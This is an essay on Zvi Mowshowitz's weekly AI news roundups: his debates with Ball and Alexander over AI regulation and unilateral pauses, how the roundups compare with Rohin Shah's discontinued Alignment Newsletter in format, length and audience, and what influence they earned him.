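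Mowshowitz thought that requiring permission before release could be right if the government did it well, since defenders needed time to fix their systems before attackers got hold of such models. But he thought officials had systematically avoided preparing to do it in an orderly and informed way. In the LessWrong copy of the post, he warned that deciding case by case makes planning impossible and "enables massive corruption". He also wondered whether the White House was withholding Mythos from European companies for security reasons or to punish them.

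This resembles Ball's 2024 question about whose discretion would decide. Mowshowitz had then treated official discretion as a reason not to fear a strict law, but now he feared what officials would do with that discretion when there was no such law. The positions are compatible, since SB 1047 would have given companies a written standard and a court to appeal to. But the episode makes Ball's worry look more serious than Mowshowitz allowed at the time.

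In June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of leading models before release. Like an earlier draft, which Lawfare quoted, the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Mowshowitz mocked the disclaimer and said the order was a licensing requirement in practice, because no leading company could safely decline. He welcomed one change from the draft, which cut the government's time with each model from up to 90 days to up to 30. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, took the same view of the order. Later that month it pointed out that the administration had already revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable, and that OpenAI appeared to have limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

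### Against Alexander on SURA

By November 2026 Mowshowitz was arguing with Alexander, his most prominent convert on SB 1047, about SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), Alexander's name for a strategy he opposes. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alexander's definition. Under SURA, AI companies that take the dangers seriously must stop even if their rivals carry on, and their employees should quit, including those who work on safety. Countries that share the concern should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others do not.

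Both men want a global pause but doubt it will happen, so Alexander wants to protect a fallback he calls Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarizes the plan critically in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In his summary, the more careful companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become truly dangerous, they pause together, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Alexander fears that telling careful people to quit would ruin this plan for the sake of a pause that probably won't come.

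Mowshowitz called the importance of a fallback Alexander's strongest point. He admitted he was very unsure whether anyone could make AI safe under Plan C, but he expected reasonable versions of SURA to help even the fallback, although extreme ones might hurt it. He thought resignations were an effective way to raise the alarm, and that racing uses up time. He set out Alexander's case in his own words before answering it, and granted that several points were at least partly true. Despite the title, he treated Alexander more fairly than he had treated Ball.

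Part of the dispute is about which version of SURA to judge. In Alexander's definition, its supporters have no plan for what to do if the race continues. Irving (2026) objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that this is the weak version, and offers an alternative in which a company stops work on making models more capable, moves its staff to safety and products, and resumes that work if nobody follows. Alexander has since stressed that he would much prefer an agreement. In a reply to Buterin, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he ranks a pause by everyone first and a pause among the most careful companies second.

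Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree most clearly about whether someone should keep working at one of the careful companies while no such agreement exists. Alexander rejects the idea that this person is obliged to leave. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to stay.

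## Readers, length and the comparison with the Alignment Newsletter

A weekly digest is mainly for the many people who can't spend as much time on AI as Mowshowitz, Ball and Alexander do. Before AI #1, people working on AI safety already had one, the Alignment Newsletter. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, sent the first issue to himself and one test recipient on 9 April 2018. A year later, in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he wrote that nearly everyone in the field was reading it.

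### How Shah's newsletter worked

Shah wrote for technical safety researchers and mainly wanted to tell them about work outside their own specialities. Each paper or blog post got a signed summary and usually a separately labelled opinion. He wanted the summary of a paper to be more useful than its abstract, introduction and conclusion, so that most readers could skip the original. But he thought the opinions were probably the key feature. People write papers about ideas they already consider important, and many write to impress, so someone who was not involved in the work could help readers judge how much a result mattered. He worried that his own posts did not get this kind of outside assessment.

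Shah also kept every summary in a searchable spreadsheet, sorted by category. He said people should think of him as maintaining the spreadsheet and "incidentally" sending out a list of changes every week. Readers could search for a paper's title and read the summary before deciding whether to open the paper. The spreadsheet left out most work from before 2018, and Shah often skipped good papers on agent foundations, a mathematical branch of alignment theory, because he found them hard to understand.

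In 2019 each issue took Shah about 15 hours, plus a few more from two other researchers, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks. He then recruited more help. That September the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley group where he was studying, reported in *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) that the newsletter now had eight active summarisers, who could choose to be paid, and a separate publisher, Georg Arndt.

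The Alignment Newsletter had 889 subscribers in April 2019. Shah estimated that safety and policy researchers could account for only 100 to 200 of them, so he picked 25 subscribers at random to find out who the others were. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk, and he could not easily find another five. The list kept growing without any publicity. According to the *Alignment Newsletter* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, the newsletter had over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022.

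### Why it stopped

Shah had cut back the newsletter's coverage long before he stopped writing it. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), he explained that his views on alignment had settled and he had become choosier about what researchers needed to know. He wrote longer explanations of fewer papers, and sometimes gave a whole issue to one subject. He admitted that he chose papers partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment, and warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work.

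The newsletter had slipped to every other week in the summer of 2019, and the extra writers got it back to a weekly schedule. But by April 2021 more than half of the nine people who could contribute had stopped writing summaries, and the others wrote only occasionally. Shah decided to stop recruiting, since he now saw the newsletter as being about his own views.

The gaps between issues then grew longer. *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018), his index of the issues on LessWrong, lists #172 under the title "Sorry for the long hiatus!" In that issue, Shah explained that he had been very busy and was a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He intended to start again, though perhaps not every week. Only one more issue followed, #173, about new language models from DeepMind, where Shah was by then working. Its audio version came out on 21 July 2022, according to *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*.

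### More news than one person can summarize

Shah and Mowshowitz both ended up with more material than a weekly issue could hold. Shah cut his coverage, while Mowshowitz wrote more, splitting issues and adding standalone posts. This is probably partly because Mowshowitz does this for a living. Shah was fitting the newsletter around his research, and he estimated that it added 300 to 400 hours to his work in its first year. Mowshowitz also writes fast. He says on the About page of Don't Worry About the Vase that he can generally finish a post in three hours if he already knows what he wants to say.

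Mowshowitz left nearly everything technical out of *AI #1*, whereas Shah's Alignment Newsletter mostly covered technical papers. Mowshowitz's weekly issues now have a section on alignment, but it is only one of about thirty.

Shah's format makes it easier to separate facts from opinion, because a reader could read his summary of a paper without reading his opinion of it. Mowshowitz alternates between quotation and comment, and his verdict sometimes comes before any evidence, as in the headings "Astra Looks Pretty Misaligned to Me" and "Anthropic Must Stop Deprecating Claude Models". Readers are unlikely to mistake this for neutral reporting, but those who disagree with him have to work harder to find out what happened.

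Mowshowitz's newsletter is also much longer. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast* lists issue #173 at 16 minutes 43 seconds, which is about 2,500 words at a normal speaking pace. LessWrong estimated that AI #195 would take an hour to read, which is roughly 14,000 words at 240 words a minute. By these estimates, AI #195 is almost six times as long, though both newsletters varied in length. Shah suspected in 2019 that even his own was too long for most people to finish.

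Old items are much easier to find in Shah's newsletter, at least up to 2022. A reader can find a paper he summarized in 2019 within seconds by searching his spreadsheet. Someone looking for a remark Mowshowitz made in 2024 can search the blog, but it helps to remember his wording or the week. The recurring headings help with broad subjects such as employment, since most of that news is under "They Took Our Jobs", but they are less useful for finding a single paper, which could be under any of several joke headings or in a standalone post.

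Shah worried that if everyone in a field reads the same newsletter, they may all come to believe something because they read it there, and then grow too confident because everyone else believes it too. He thought this could happen only with big ideas that he repeated often, and even then he was not very worried. He had often argued against the view of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and plenty of researchers still held it. Mowshowitz repeats his big ideas nearly every week, so by Shah's reasoning the risk is greater with him. But Alexander, who trusted Mowshowitz on SB 1047, still opposed him on SURA.

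### Was it a successor?

Neither Shah nor Mowshowitz seems to have called AI #N a successor to the Alignment Newsletter. Mowshowitz started his roundups seven months after Shah's last issue, but he was writing about the Bing chatbot and using the format of his Covid posts.

About four years after Shah's last issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a LessWrong user asked who came closest to being the Matt Levine of AI safety, referring to the Bloomberg columnist who makes finance entertaining and easy to follow. The user thought the newsletter had once been something like that. When someone suggested Mowshowitz, the user replied that they wanted something more technical, more analytical and more focused on safety. A commenter on *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources* had earlier recommended his roundup as "pretty in-depth" but noted that it wasn't exclusively about safety.

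The caveat is fair, because Mowshowitz does only part of Shah's job. He reads a great deal every week and tells people what he thinks of it, for a wider audience than Shah's, but he doesn't try to keep researchers up to date on one another's papers or maintain a reference database. His digest is also less suited to helping newcomers learn the field without a mentor, which Shah valued as another use of his newsletter.

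Other publications do some of this work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* began in 2023, and its early issues had estimated reading times of four or five minutes on the EA Forum. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses a few papers or topics in depth each week in his newsletter *Import AI*. In 2019, Shah mentioned *Import AI* as another newsletter that succeeded partly because of its opinions.

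### 97,000 words in half a month

People who recommend Mowshowitz often complain about how much he writes. In February 2024 Ball called him "ridiculously prolific" in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* and put his output at well over 10,000 words a week. That is at least 42 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute.

Two years later there was far more to read. *Who I Follow* (2026), from the newsletter Against Moloch, counted 11 posts by Mowshowitz in the first half of April, totaling about 97,000 words, and compared this to a novel. At the same reading speed they would take about 6 hours 45 minutes, or a little over three hours a week. Anthropic's Mythos was in the news, which may have made some posts longer than usual, but the number of posts was normal. Mowshowitz says he usually publishes five a week.

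Only two numbered issues were due in that half-month, so most of the 11 posts were standalone. The complaint is therefore mainly about the blog as a whole, and someone who reads only the weekly digest has much less to read.

The Against Moloch writer still put Mowshowitz first among 38 recommendations: "If I could only follow one person, it would unquestionably be Zvi." The writer reads all of his posts but advises everyone else to skim them for the most interesting parts. Mowshowitz similarly encourages people to read whatever they find most valuable, and uses bold in the contents list to suggest where to look.

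That works better in some weeks than in others. In AI #196, Mowshowitz bolded six of 31 headings and gave nearly all of them a short remark. Two weeks earlier, in AI #194, he announced that he was about to give a talk on how to keep up with AI on a limited time budget. He listed that issue's 35 headings with no bold and no remarks, so a busy reader could only go by the titles, including "It's a Secret to Everyone", which doesn't identify its topic.

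Mowshowitz covers so much because, as he wrote in *Substack and Other Blog Recommendations* (Mowshowitz, 2025), the whole point of his AI blog is that people shouldn't need to read AI Twitter or the other AI blogs. Three hours a week would be a good use of time if it replaced all of that. It doesn't for the Against Moloch writer, an unusually demanding reader who spends several hours a day on AI news. That writer reads everything Mowshowitz publishes and still follows dozens of other sources, including Transformer, which often has news that many of the others lack.

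But few people need to know as much about AI as someone who writes a newsletter about it. For most readers, Mowshowitz's roundups probably do replace much of what they would otherwise read. For those who find them too long, he suggests Peter Wildeford's The Power Law, which he calls "shorter and sweeter". He admits that Wildeford often finds things he himself would have missed.

Some readers have tried using AI to shorten the posts. Lee.aao made a 15-minute AI-generated podcast from several of them, to listen to on walks or while doing chores, and asked other readers for feedback because it was hard to tell how much nuance was missing. Quite a lot might be missing, since much of a weekly issue is already Mowshowitz's selection and summary of what other people wrote.

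### How many people read it

Mowshowitz says about half of his subscribers arrive through recommendations from other blogs, which Substack shows people when they sign up for something else. He says he never tried to get these recommendations and has turned down every offer to trade them. They show that other writers respect him, but a new subscriber can accept one with a click, so some of these subscribers may hardly read him.

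Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists *Don't Worry About the Vase* at 99th and 95th in Substack's official charts, but a rank isn't enough to work out how many readers the blog has.

Shah was more open about his audience. He reported that the share of subscribers who opened a typical issue fell from just over 50% in 2019 to about 39% in 2021, while the number of people opening it roughly doubled, from 450 to 950. But he could not tell what readers got out of the newsletter. About half of the LessWrong copies have no comments, and in 2019 he heard from readers about the content only once every three or four weeks.

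### What the weekly issues earned him

Named readers are better evidence of influence than a subscriber count. Ball is the most useful example because he recommended the blog, and singled out its detailed weekly writeups, while arguing against it. He later advised the White House on AI and then joined OpenAI, though his earlier recommendation doesn't show that he used the digest in either job. The economist Tyler Cowen has supported the blog with links and through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. Mowshowitz called this help invaluable while complaining that Cowen's writing on AI had become slanted.

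Invitations to speak also suggest that people value his knowledge of AI news. The podcasts 80,000 Hours and The Cognitive Revolution have both interviewed him about developments in AI. At The Takeoff, a conference held in Washington in November 2026, he gave a talk on keeping up with AI, the problem the weekly issues are meant to solve. Nate Silver also interviewed him for *On the Edge*, but that book is about gambling and risk, so the interview may have had more to do with his past as a professional card player.

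In *AI #196* he wrote that he was thankful to be trusted to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in, but he did not give the sum or say whose money it was. This is a stronger sign of trust than a subscription or an invitation, because other people's money depends on his judgement. The weekly series can't have earned him the role, because he was already recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder, in 2021, more than a year before *AI #1*. It may have helped him keep the role or brought him larger sums.

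His clearest success at changing someone's mind also came from other work. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, Alexander credited a long FAQ on the blog and a magazine article, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* (Mowshowitz, 2024). Aaronson likewise sent readers to a Mowshowitz post about the bill. The weekly issues probably helped by giving him an audience and a reputation for close reading. The recommendations are clearer evidence of what the issues themselves achieved. Ball named the weekly writeups, and the Against Moloch writer picked AI #163 from 11 recent posts as the example of Mowshowitz's work.
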